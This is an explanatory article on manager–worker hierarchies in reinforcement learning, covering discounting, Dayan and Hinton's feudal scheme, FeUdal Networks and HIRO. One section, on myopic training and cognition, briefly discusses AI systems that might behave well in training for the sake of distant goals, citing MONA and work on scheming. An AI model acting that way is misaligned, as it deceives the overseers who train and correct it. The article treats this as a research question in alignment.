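# Manager–worker hierarchies in reinforcement learning and the separation of long-range competence from action

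## How a manager and a worker share one learning problem

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that divides control of one agent between policies that make decisions at different rates. In the usual two-level design, a manager periodically issues a command, and a worker takes the individual actions that carry it out. The manager learns from success at the whole job, while in many designs the worker learns only from success at the current command. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers have kept returning to it because standard reinforcement learning performs poorly on jobs that take hundreds or thousands of steps.

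### States, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its position and sensor readings), takes an action and receives a number, the reward, after which the environment moves to a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods weight that sum by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its face value:

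G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The agent then expects to continue for roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is called its effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 500 steps away is worth less than one per cent of its undiscounted value. For γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A controller that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of two seconds.

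A value function estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state. An agent with accurate action values does not need to simulate the future, because it can take the action with the highest value. Distant consequences then shape its behaviour even though it does not predict them when it acts.

Murphy's smallest example is a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. The lower exit gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0, stepping down from the last square is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, so an agent two squares from the exit has no basis for choosing. With γ = 1, both directions are worth 1 in the middle square, since an agent that steps up can still come back, so the values don't favour the shorter route. With γ = 0.9, stepping down is worth 1 in the last square, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the first, while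 stepping up from the middle is worth only 0.73. The highest-valued action in every square now leads toward the lower exit.

The agent has to learn these numbers. It can average the returns it gets at the end of each episode (one run from start to finish), but these averages are noisy because each return adds up many chance events. The common alternative is bootstrapping, where after every step the agent moves its estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. In Murphy's corridor, where all estimates start at zero, the first episode teaches the agent only that stepping down from the last square is worth 1. The second episode puts 0.9 on the middle square and the third puts 0.81 on the first, so the reward affects the estimates one square further back with each episode.

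### Why late and rare rewards are hard to learn from

Learning is easy in a task with three squares, but it goes wrong in more than one way when the task has a thousand steps and a single reward at the end.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulties with a toy task, a combination lock made of a long row of states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. An agent that guesses gets through ten states without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts, and through twenty about once in a million. The exploration problem is that, until the agent first reaches the goal, its rewards are the same whatever it does.

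Park and colleagues then removed the need for exploration by giving the learner a dataset that covered the lock evenly, but long locks still caused trouble. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, they compared a learner that bootstraps from the next state with one that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it bootstraps. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the locks grew. Its estimates matched their immediate training targets about as well as the other learner's did, but were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Each estimate picks up the errors of the estimate it learned from, so small errors accumulate along the chain. On the longest lock, that chain has 4,096 links for the one-step learner and 64 for the other. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

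Even with perfect value estimates, the policy would be hard to learn. The right action toward a distant goal can depend on everything in between, and a single network must learn that whole mapping. Park and colleagues propose splitting it between two policies, one that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks actions to reach it. They ran no separate toy experiment on this policy difficulty, relying instead on earlier work and their larger robotics benchmarks.

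However, cutting a long problem into short pieces can discard information needed to choose the best policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner confined to fixed-length segments of recorded behaviour may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even in simple deterministic environments and with unlimited data. For example, if two routes look equally good for ten steps and differ only afterwards, the learner cannot tell which is better from ten-step segments, however many it has. It needs another source of information about what happens beyond the segment, and in a hierarchy that source is the manager.

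### The two-level loop

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to a room 1,000 steps away, and the task reward is 1 on arrival and 0 before then. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) starts from the simplest arrangement, in which the manager chooses a new command every c steps. In this example, c is 10.

The manager receives the current state and outputs a subgoal, such as a position two metres down the corridor. At each of the next ten steps, the worker receives the current state and the subgoal and takes an action. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the worker also receives the state in which the manager set the subgoal and the number of steps since then. After each action, the system computes an intrinsic reward for the worker, such as the negative of the remaining distance to the subgoal.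 It also collects the task rewards from the ten steps and stores them with the subgoal as a single piece of experience for the manager, as *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes for the system HIRO. The manager then receives the new state and picks the next subgoal, whether or not the worker reached the last one.

The parcel room is now 100 manager decisions away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a flat agent, which has a single policy and no manager, initially gives the delivery a weight of about 0.00004. A manager that applies the same factor once per decision gives it a weight of 0.37. If the manager instead kept the original discount per step, about 0.90 per decision, the weight of the distant reward would not improve, but the manager's chain of bootstrapped estimates would still be ten times shorter. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field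 by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives this shortening as a main reason why learning and planning become more tractable. The worker has to learn only what happens within ten steps, and it receives a reward at every step.

In the lecture notes *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu describes how the manager and the worker depend on each other. The manager must issue subgoals that help with the task and that the worker can reach, while the worker must practise on the subgoals that the manager will actually issue. If engineers train the two levels separately and then freeze both, small mismatches can compound over a long task.

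Designers must also choose when control returns to the manager. A fixed interval is simple, but a long one delays recovery from a bad subgoal, and a very short one leaves the manager choosing almost every movement. Control can instead return when the worker finishes, which requires a reliable test of completion. A test that misses a success can leave the agent stuck on one subgoal forever, and, as Liu points out, a false positive lets the manager plan from a state the worker never reached.

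The worker's reward varies between designs. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* covers some that train each lower-level policy directly on the task reward and others, such as HIRO, that use only the distance to the subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues locate the hierarchy in the learning algorithm rather than in a split between two modules, and they allow for cases in which a single network holds all the subgoals implicitly.

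### Myopic training and myopic cognition

The division of labour interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Many of the field's worries concern systems with distant goals, because such a system may have reason to behave well during training for the sake of what it can do later. If short-sighted parts can produce long-range results, a system could be competent at long tasks without the component that acts pursuing distant goals. The essay *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* argues that an optimiser aiming only at producing the right action could do powerful long-term work and never have an incentive to deceive.

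"Short-sighted" can describe a system's training or its cognition, and the argument depends on the second, which is harder to achieve. Myopic training credits an action only with rewards that arrive soon after it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats the strict case, in which γ = 0 and the effective horizon is one step. A system has myopic cognition if its decisions give no weight to distant consequences, whatever process produced it. By contrast, a system with far-sighted consequentialist cognition predicts the distant outcomes of its possible actions and compares how good they are.

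Farquhar and colleagues observe that myopically trained agents can still have policies that work over longer stretches of time. They give the example of language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. This coherence shows that a one-step training signal can produce long-range structure in behaviour, but it does not prove that the model has distant goals.

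*Open Problems with Myopia*, an alignment essay, illustrates the gap with a button that gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and a penalty of 10 in the next. Training that stops at the episode's end counts only the 1, so it favours pressing. An agent that does not press the button might be trading present reward for future reward, or it might have no interest in the future and simply have "do not press the button" as its immediate goal. Its behaviour alone does not identify the cognition behind it. The essay uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent internally tries to maximise. Designers set the reward directly but influence the utility only through training. The essay also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

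In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the closely related question of whether a model may form goals that extend beyond the period training directly pressures it to care about. For a worker with a ten-step reward, that period may be very short.

### Three questions about separation

Whether a hierarchy separates long-range competence from action is really three questions, and one design can answer them differently.

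The parcel robot's worker is rewarded for closing the distance to a point in the corridor, and it receives just as much reward when the manager has picked a useless point. The task still influences the worker indirectly, because a manager trained on deliveries chooses which points the worker practises on. If the designers add the delivery reward to the worker's own, the influence becomes direct.

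Whether the worker knows the task depends on its inputs and on what it learned in earlier training. In Liu's formulation, only the manager receives the task command, while the worker receives an observation and a subgoal. But the observation can reveal the task, as when the worker's camera shows the address on the parcel. A worker can also be rewarded for a task without being told what it is. For example, a worker that trains on the delivery reward in a single building needs no task description among its inputs.

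The computation that looks far ahead can happen in the manager, outside the agent, or partly in the worker. The manager is the obvious place for it, though a manager with a good value function may do little more than look up the results of past training. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, an overseer judges how useful each action will be later and rewards the agent for it immediately, so the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer. The worker can also do some of this computation, depending on how much each subgoal leaves open. If the parcel robot's manager issued a command every 500 steps instead of every ten, the worker would take over much of the route-finding, even though the reward formula and the kinds of input stayed the same.

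## Feudal reinforcement learning and FeUdal Networks

The parcel robot's worker earns the same reward whether or not the point it reaches is useful. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) made this a design principle. It modeled the hierarchy on a fiefdom, where each manager has absolute power over the level directly below and answers to the level above. Managers set tasks and give rewards and punishments, and only the lowest level acts in the world. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind rebuilt the idea with neural networks as FeUdal Networks, but they included the task reward in the worker's training, so the later system is a much weaker example of separation than its name suggests.

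### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding means that a manager rewards its worker for obeying a command whether or not this serves the manager's own task. The worker receives its full reward for carrying out a mistaken command and nothing for failing at a command, even if it accidentally does what the manager needed. Early in training many commands are poor, and a worker whose reward depended on the whole task would have almost nothing to learn from. Dayan and Hinton note that with reward hiding, the lower levels can become competent at small tasks before the agent has ever reached its main goal.

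Commands initially have no meaning for the worker. It receives each command as an extra input alongside the current state and learns which actions bring reward when that command is present, so a command comes to mean the behaviour it triggers after training.

Information hiding limits what each level can observe. A worker receives its manager's command but not the command that the manager received from above. A manager observes the world only as finely as its own decisions require, and it doesn't observe the choices its worker made along the way. It does need to observe whether the worker fulfilled the command and roughly how much effort that took. If the parcel robot had three levels, the bottom level might be told to reach the end of a corridor, but not that someone in a particular room is waiting for a parcel. The top level would observe that the robot had changed floors, but not which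 corridors it took. Hiding information keeps each level's learning problem small, because a level has to learn only about the distinctions it can observe.

### The quartered maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze with a U-shaped barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They repeatedly divided the maze into quarters, down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each region. A 32-by-32 maze needs five rounds of division. The intermediate levels use five commands. Four send the agent north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region of the same size. The fifth, "search here", tells the levels below to look for the goal inside the current region. This is the only command at the top level, which has no neighbouring regions, and it is unavailable at the bottom because an agent can't search within a single square.

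If the agent starts in the north-west quarter and the goal is in the north-east, the top-level command is to search the whole maze, and the next command down is to go east. The level below receives "east" and the agent's position among the four parts of its quarter, then picks a coarse move towards the eastern edge. At the lowest level, the agent steps to a neighbouring square. Control returns to a manager when the agent enters a different region at that manager's level. Each level learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates an action's value using the best action value in the next state. Here, the values represent path lengths at each level's own scale.

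In Dayan and Hinton's scheme, a manager updates its values only when the levels below have carried out its command. If the command was "east" and the agent moved south, the manager learns nothing from the move, because it would otherwise credit or blame the command for the results of disobedience. Lower levels rarely obey at first, so the rule discards a lot of early experience, and learning starts at the bottom of the hierarchy and works upwards. Later the upper levels help the lower ones, because working out what to do is easier among four quarters than among 1,024 squares.

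Dayan and Hinton compared this agent with a flat Q-learner on the 32×32 maze, measuring the average number of steps to the goal over all starting squares. The feudal agent was slower at first, wasting many moves on impossible commands and on searches in the wrong regions. It later learned much faster than the flat agent, because once its upper levels had learned that the goal was in another part of the maze, it could go straight there without exploring every square on the way. In tests on mazes of different sizes, this advantage outweighed the early waste sooner on more complex tasks.

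The same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. The feudal agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned how to get around the maze, whereas the flat agent had learned only routes to the old goal.

The two kinds of command explain this mixture of slow and fast relearning. A worker can obey "east" without any information about the goal, so that skill still works when the goal moves. Obeying "search here" requires finding the goal, so the lower levels in that region learn where it is, and what they have learned becomes wrong when it moves. The 1992 system hid the task reward from its lower levels, but the "search here" command still gave them a local version of the task.

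The quartering caused some detours. On one square, for example, the trained agent moved north when south would have been better. Klissarov and colleagues describe such losses as one of the general trade-offs of using a hierarchy that fits the problem poorly.

Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, and they asked readers to interpret the curves with care. They also noted that the method needs a sensible, preferably natural, way of dividing up the space. It can be very inefficient because each worker must learn every command its manager might give, including commands that don't help with the task. For example, the trained agent could travel efficiently between quarters that no route to the current goal crossed. For this reason, Dayan and Hinton expected the method to be useful mainly where tasks change.

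Hiding the larger goal from a worker can prevent it from finding a more direct solution than its manager's commands allow, but giving every worker all the information would leave each with a problem as large as the original one. Dayan and Hinton's most serious concern was that a manager's coarse state can omit relevant details. Two positions in the same region have the same manager state, but a wall may make the command "east" easy to carry out from one and nearly impossible from the other. The manager's state then doesn't determine what will happen next, which can make the problem insoluble at that level.

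Researchers were already trying the alternative to reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton describe work by Jameson (1992) in which two learning agents, one above the other, learned to balance a pole. In one version, the lower agent learned from how closely it followed the trajectory the upper agent set. In the other, both agents received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to balance the pole for long periods.

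### Convergence when both levels learn

Another difficulty with feudal systems, which the maze experiment didn't resolve, is that the manager's environment changes while the worker is learning, because the same command keeps producing different results. The usual proofs that Q-learning reaches the right values assume a fixed environment.

In 2023, Carvalho, Melo and Santos showed that every level of a feudal hierarchy trained with Q-learning reaches its correct values with probability 1. As Carvalho explains in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), they first showed that the manager's environment changes smoothly as the worker's policy changes, and then that Q-learning still converges in an environment that changes but gradually settles down.

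Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study a case where each level depends on the other. Their manager picks a goal every T steps, and the worker receives the state, the goal and the number of steps since the manager set it. The worker's return includes rewards from after the goal expires, so the value at the last step of a period depends on which goal the manager is likely to pick next, even if all the worker's reward comes from reaching goals. The convergence proof requires finitely many states, bounded rewards and continued exploration, and the manager must learn ever more slowly relative to the worker. The manager is then almost fixed while the worker learns, so the manager can treat the worker as already trained.

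The two levels converge to an equilibrium, where neither can improve its own return by changing its policy alone. This doesn't guarantee the best policy for the task. If the worker's reward were badly designed, the manager would learn to get the best return it can from a worker that pursues the wrong goal. In Manenti and Iannelli's grid world, though, the manager and worker reached the same task reward as a flat Q-learner. Both levels also observe the full state, so the guarantee doesn't address Dayan and Hinton's concern about managers with a coarse view.

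### Goals as directions in a learned space

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, point out that the feudal scheme also requires designers to fix the commands and the rewards for obeying them before learning starts. Compass directions are an obvious choice of commands in a grid, but a video game gives the agent only pixels, with no regions marked out.

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) had the manager learn the state space in which it sets goals. At every step, one shared network turns the screen into a list of numbers that both levels receive. The manager converts this list into a point s in its state space, then outputs a goal g, an arrow of length 1 in that space. The arrow gives the direction in which the state should change over the next c steps, with c = 10.

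The worker has its own memory and produces 16 numbers for each available action. The system adds up the manager's recent goals, compresses the sum into another 16 numbers, and multiplies these with each action's numbers to get a score for that action. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The compression step has no constant term, so it can't learn to output the same signal regardless of the goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose this so that the manager's goals would always influence the worker's actions.

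The manager in this design issues a new arrow at every step, whereas the parcel robot's manager waits ten steps between commands. Summing the arrows makes the commands vary smoothly. The manager works on a slower timescale because it is trained to choose each arrow based on what has happened ten steps later. Its memory is also divided into ten groups that update in turn, one per step, so that information lasts longer.

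The rule for training the manager is:

∇gₜ = Aₜ · ∇cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Here sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ is the agent's actual movement in the learned space, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions match. Aₜ, the advantage, is the task return that followed minus the manager's estimate of that return. The update turns the goal towards the direction the agent moved if the return was higher than estimated, and away from it if the return was lower.

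Under Dayan and Hinton's 1992 rule, the manager did not learn from a move that its worker hadn't carried out as ordered. In FeUdal Networks, if the worker disobeys and happens to find a reward, the manager learns to order that movement next time.

The formula can be derived from policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage by following the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. For a manager, the relevant "action" is the movement the worker produces, whose probability is hard to calculate. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the directions of these movements follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is bell-shaped and centered on the direction the manager ordered. The logarithm of the probability is then the cosine plus a constant, which gives the formula. The assumption becomes more accurate as the worker learns to follow the manager's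 directions.

The worker's intrinsic reward uses the same measure:

rₜ = average over i = 1, …, 10 of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

Each term compares a recent goal with the movement since the manager issued it. Suppose the goal was (1, 0) and the state has since moved by (3, 4). Multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives 3. Dividing this by the lengths of the goal and the movement, 1 and 5, gives a similarity of 0.6. A movement of (6, 8) would also score 0.6, because the length of the movement doesn't affect the score. Movement in the direction of the goal scores 1, movement at right angles to it scores 0, and movement in the opposite direction scores −1.

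Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary point. A direction can also be useful in many places, as in the submarine game Seaquest, where "swim up for air" makes sense almost anywhere on the screen. When they replaced directions with fixed target points, performance fell.

In FeUdal Networks, the manager learns from the task reward alone. The whole network is differentiable, so it would usually be trained end to end, with gradients from the worker's actions flowing back through the goals into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked these gradients because they would turn a goal into whatever internal signal happened to improve the next action, rather than a direction worth taking. Rewarding the worker for following such a goal would make little sense.

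The learned goals seem to be meaningful. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, they pointed most consistently towards recognisable waypoints, two of which roughly matched the ladder and the key that earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. In Seaquest, the researchers recorded goals during play and then held one constant for a whole episode. The submarine stayed in different areas depending on the goal, and with one goal it surfaced for oxygen.

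### The worker's mixed reward

For the question of separation, the most important line in the paper is the worker's objective. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that Dayan and Hinton advocated hiding the environment's reward from the lower levels completely, and that they themselves take "a softer approach". Their worker maximises

R + αRᴵ

where R is the return from the task reward, Rᴵ is the return from the intrinsic reward and α sets the balance. They drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each training run. *HERAKLES* (2025), which uses a re-implementation of FeUdal Networks as a baseline, keeps the weighted sum and sets α to 0.5.

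Because the mixture includes task reward, the worker can sometimes gain by departing from the manager's direction. Suppose a detour loses the worker 0.8 of intrinsic reward but earns a task reward of 1. With α = 0.5, the net gain is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Under strict reward hiding, the worker would not receive the task reward, so the detour would only reduce its total.

The worker also gets a good deal of information about the task. It receives the same processed screen as the manager, and its critic, which estimates future returns, learns values for both the task reward and the intrinsic reward. In a set of 3D memory tasks, every agent's observations even included the reward. Little remains of the information hiding in the 1992 design, where a worker received its command, its local position and not much else.

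The worker isn't very short-sighted either. The paper gives the discount factors, which determine the effective horizons. All the Atari agents repeated each action for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the horizons can be converted into playing time.

| Quantity | Discount factor | Steps | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span of one goal (c) | – | 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Worker, Montezuma's Revenge | 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds |
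| Manager, Montezuma's Revenge | 0.999 | 1,000 | 67 seconds |
| Worker, other Atari games | 0.95 | 20 | 1.3 seconds |
| Manager, other Atari games | 0.95 or 0.99 | 20 or 100 | 1.3 or 7 seconds |

On Montezuma's Revenge, then, the worker's horizon is ten times as long as the span of a goal. The first reward comes from picking up a key, which takes about 70 actions according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). With γ = 0.99, a reward 70 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, for a worker at the starting position. The key's reward therefore affects the worker's learning directly and fairly strongly, whatever goal the manager sets. With γ = 0.95, the weight would be below 0.03.

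A high score on this game is therefore poor evidence that a worker with a short horizon can produce long-range results under a manager with a longer one, because the worker could have learned to value the first key without the manager. The experiments on other Atari games, where the worker's horizon was 20 steps, come closer to testing this, but the worker still received the task reward.

### What the Atari results and the ablations show

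Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FeUdal Networks with a flat agent that had a standard recurrent memory (an LSTM) and about as many parameters. On Montezuma's Revenge, the flat agent took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for clearing the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks cleared the room in fewer than 200 million steps and then visited several others, scoring up to 2,600 points. That was a strong result for 2017, though only a little over half of the 4,753 points that researchers now use as the human reference.

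The comparison changed several things at once. On Montezuma's Revenge, the flat agent's discount factor was 0.99, while the manager's was 0.999. The hierarchical agent also trained its memory over stretches of 400 steps, compared with 40 for the flat agent. Longer stretches do not seem to have helped the flat agent, whose performance on the other Atari games fell when the researchers increased them to 100. The researchers also searched more settings for the flat agent on Montezuma's Revenge than they had planned, because otherwise it made no progress.

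Results on the other games varied. FeUdal Networks with the far-sighted manager far outperformed every alternative on Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar. Flat agents failed completely on the racing game Enduro. All the agents did equally well on Hero and Space Invaders, while flat agents were better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout. The best agent on Seaquest and Breakout was a flat one with a horizon of 20 steps, which suggests that these games reward quick reactions more than planning.

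The best agent on Frostbite was a FeUdal Network that beat the rest by a factor of seven, even though its manager and worker had the same discount factor, 0.95, and so neither had a longer horizon than the other. Shortening the span of a goal from ten steps to one reduced performance, but by less than most of the other changes tested. A good part of the benefit must have come from something other than looking further ahead, such as the extra training signal that the goals provide.

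The ablations, which removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, include the closest thing to a direct test of reward hiding. In one variant, the worker learned from intrinsic reward alone, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed. This purely feudal version did worse than the full system but better than three other variants, one with fixed target points, one that trained the manager through the worker's gradients, and one that trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient.

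So in these games the system could still learn when the worker never received the task reward, though it performed worse. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that giving the worker the task reward helps, but they didn't establish why. The worker may use the reward to correct bad commands. It may also learn sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for the manager to become competent.

A small experiment by Manenti and Iannelli fits the second explanation. They added the task reward to their worker's reward with different weights, and any positive weight made learning converge faster in the grid world. The original paper's results for α suggest the best mixture depends on the game. On Gravitar and Amidar, agents with a higher weight on obedience scored higher, while on other games the best α could be well below 1.

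Some later systems again hide the task reward from the worker. In *DHP* (2025) and *MRS* (2025), workers are rewarded only for the similarity between the state they reach and the goal state they receive. Both systems use a similarity measure that depends on distance as well as direction. A state of (3, 4) scores just 0.12 against a goal of (1, 0), where the plain cosine would give 0.6. These workers train on short imagined sequences of K steps, but they too learn from a critic that estimates rewards further ahead. A manager–worker system can therefore work without the mixed reward used in 2017.

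### What later agents did on the same games

Flat agents soon overtook FeUdal Networks on Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus is one network's error in predicting the output of another, randomly initialised network, and this error shrinks as a type of screen becomes familiar. The method was the first to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The bonus is computed internally, but it rewards novelty rather than obedience to a command.

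*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. It scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge and about 250,000 on Zaxxon, where FeUdal Networks had scored a little over three times an earlier hierarchical agent's roughly 6,000 points. At the start of each episode, a controller chooses one of 32 combinations of curiosity and discount factor, and the chosen policy plays the whole episode. The controller sets no subgoals, so long-range competence comes from the single level of policies below it. Their discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which gives the most far-sighted policy an effective horizon of 10,000 steps.

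The highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge now come from search. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a mean of 196,312 and a best run of 263,111. The method runs many copies of the game with random actions and restarts failed copies from the one with the most reward, breaking ties in favor of the least familiar state. It then trains a policy on the best sequences. Part of its advantage over FeUdal Networks is that it can reset the game to any earlier state during training, which an agent that learns from continuous play can't do. An earlier system, Go-Explore, also explored by searching with resets, but it kept an archive of visited states and repeatedly returned to them. It reached 43,791 without game-specific knowledge.

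None of these agents divides control between a manager and a worker, so hierarchy is unnecessary for a high score on Montezuma's Revenge, which once seemed to require it. Hierarchy can still help agents that learn from a single stream of play. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, discovers ten sub-policies during training, each of which learns from intrinsic reward alone. The network that chooses among them learns from the task reward. Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points on the game, while Rainbow and IQN, two strong flat agents, averaged 40 and 0. DreamerV3, which learns partly from imagined experience, averaged 1,829. However, Wayfarer's upper network can also take single actions itself, and it seems to do so more as a room becomes familiar, gradually taking over from the sub-policies.

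### Moving a manager to a changed worker

If the manager decides where to go and the worker decides how to get there, the manager's knowledge should remain usable when the worker's actions change. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested this by taking an agent trained with every action repeated for four frames and letting it choose a new action in every frame. Each action then lasted a quarter as long, so the worker needed four times as many to cover the same distance.

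The researchers adjusted the time-dependent settings. They raised the span of a goal from 10 steps to 40, made the manager's memory four times as slow, and moved the discount factors closer to 1. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.9975 to keep the same horizon in playing time. They then continued training the agent under the new conditions and compared it with a flat agent transferred in the same way, and with hierarchical and flat agents trained from scratch.

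The transferred FeUdal Network did significantly better than all of them. Its earlier training helped on every game tested, while the flat agent's helped only on Ms. Pacman. This is the paper's best evidence that the two levels hold different kinds of knowledge. The manager's knowledge of useful directions doesn't depend on how many actions it takes to follow them, whereas a flat policy mixes the two together.

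The evidence is indirect, however. The researchers copied the parameters of both the manager and the worker, and both continued to learn. Some of the advantage may come from what the worker had already learned about the games. A stricter test would pair the trained manager with a new worker.

Manenti and Iannelli tested the opposite case, in which the worker's skill stays useful while the task changes. They trained a feudal agent to reach one square in a grid of rooms and then moved the target to another room, much as Dayan and Hinton had moved the goal in their maze. During retraining, the manager explored freely while the worker used the best actions it had found. The agent converged after about 6,800 episodes, 21 per cent fewer than the 8,600 needed by an agent that started from scratch, and it ended with a higher reward.

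## HIRO and the point where the worker's horizon ends

In both of those transfer tests, one level kept what it had already learned while the other adapted. When a manager and a worker start learning together, neither has that head start, and the manager's early experience soon goes out of date because the worker's behavior changes. Ofir Nachum and colleagues at Google Brain designed HIRO, the system in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, to make that old experience usable again. They also returned to strict reward hiding, so the worker earns reward only for approaching its current subgoal, which lasts ten steps. However, the worker's learning rule still gives weight to rewards about a hundred steps away, so it isn't obvious where the worker's horizon ends.

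### Subgoals as changes in the observed state

HIRO is short for hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction. Nachum and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, whose actions are torques at its joints. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. Every ten steps, the manager receives the state and outputs a subgoal g, which is a desired change in the ant's position, height, orientation and limb angles. A subgoal can specify a move of up to 10 units along each horizontal axis, in corridors 8 units wide.

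Because the subgoal is relative to the ant's position, it has to change as the ant moves. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed formula called the goal transition function updates it:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

If the ant is at position 0 with a subgoal of +5 and moves to position 1, the new subgoal is 0 + 5 − 1 = +4, which keeps the target at position 5.

The worker's intrinsic reward is the negative distance between its new state and the target:

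rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

In the example, the worker receives −4 for its first step and would receive −3 if it then moved to position 2. The best possible reward is zero, so the worker gains by reaching the target early and staying there.

HIRO bases the worker's reward on distance in the raw observations, whereas FeUdal Networks rewarded direction in a learned space. HIRO's reward is therefore informative from the first step, before the manager has learned anything. The drawback is that the observations must make sensible subgoals. As *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out, a manager that observed camera images would have to output a whole target image.

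Only the manager receives the task reward, summed over its ten steps. The manager's input includes the location the ant must reach, and the worker's corresponding input is the subgoal, according to the notes released with HIRO's training program on GitHub (*add training code*).

### When the manager's records go stale

HIRO learns off-policy, meaning that each level stores up to 200,000 records of its experience and keeps learning from them after its policy has changed. On-policy methods, such as the one used to train FeUdal Networks, need fresh experience from the current policy and therefore much more interaction with the environment.

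The worker can safely learn from its old records because the same torques still move the ant in the same way, but the manager's records can become outdated because the result of a subgoal depends on how the worker responds to it. Suppose the manager once set a subgoal of +5 and a poorly trained worker moved the ant only +2. If the worker has since learned to cover the full distance, a manager that learns from that record will underestimate how far the subgoal moves the ant.

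*SHIRO* (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar, 2022) gives an upper bound on this drift. If an update changes the worker's action probabilities by at most ε in every state, the probabilities of where a subgoal lasting c steps leads change by at most 2εc. For ε = 0.01 and c = 10, the bound is 0.2. Small changes in the worker can therefore add up to a large change for the manager, especially when subgoals last longer.

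Nachum and colleagues' solution is to relabel old records. They leave the recorded states, actions and rewards alone and replace the subgoal with one that would lead the current worker to act as the old worker did. For each candidate subgoal g′, the system calculates a score:

score(g′) = −½ · Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g′ᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over the ten recorded steps. aᵢ is the recorded action, μ(sᵢ, g′ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the recorded state, and g′ᵢ is the candidate goal after the goal transition function has updated it to step i. Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, the score is the log probability that the current worker, with its exploration noise, would have taken the recorded actions.

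Searching every possible subgoal would take too much computation, so HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on that change. For horizontal position, the distribution has a standard deviation of 5 units, so the candidates are well spread out.

In the one-dimensional example, the candidates are +5, +2 and eight values scattered around +2. Suppose the old worker covered its two units in ten steps of 0.2. The current worker takes steps of 0.5 when asked for +5 and steps of 0.2 when asked for +2. The score is −½ × 10 × 0.3² = −0.45 for +5 and 0 for +2. The system therefore changes the label to +2, so the record now matches what the current worker would do.

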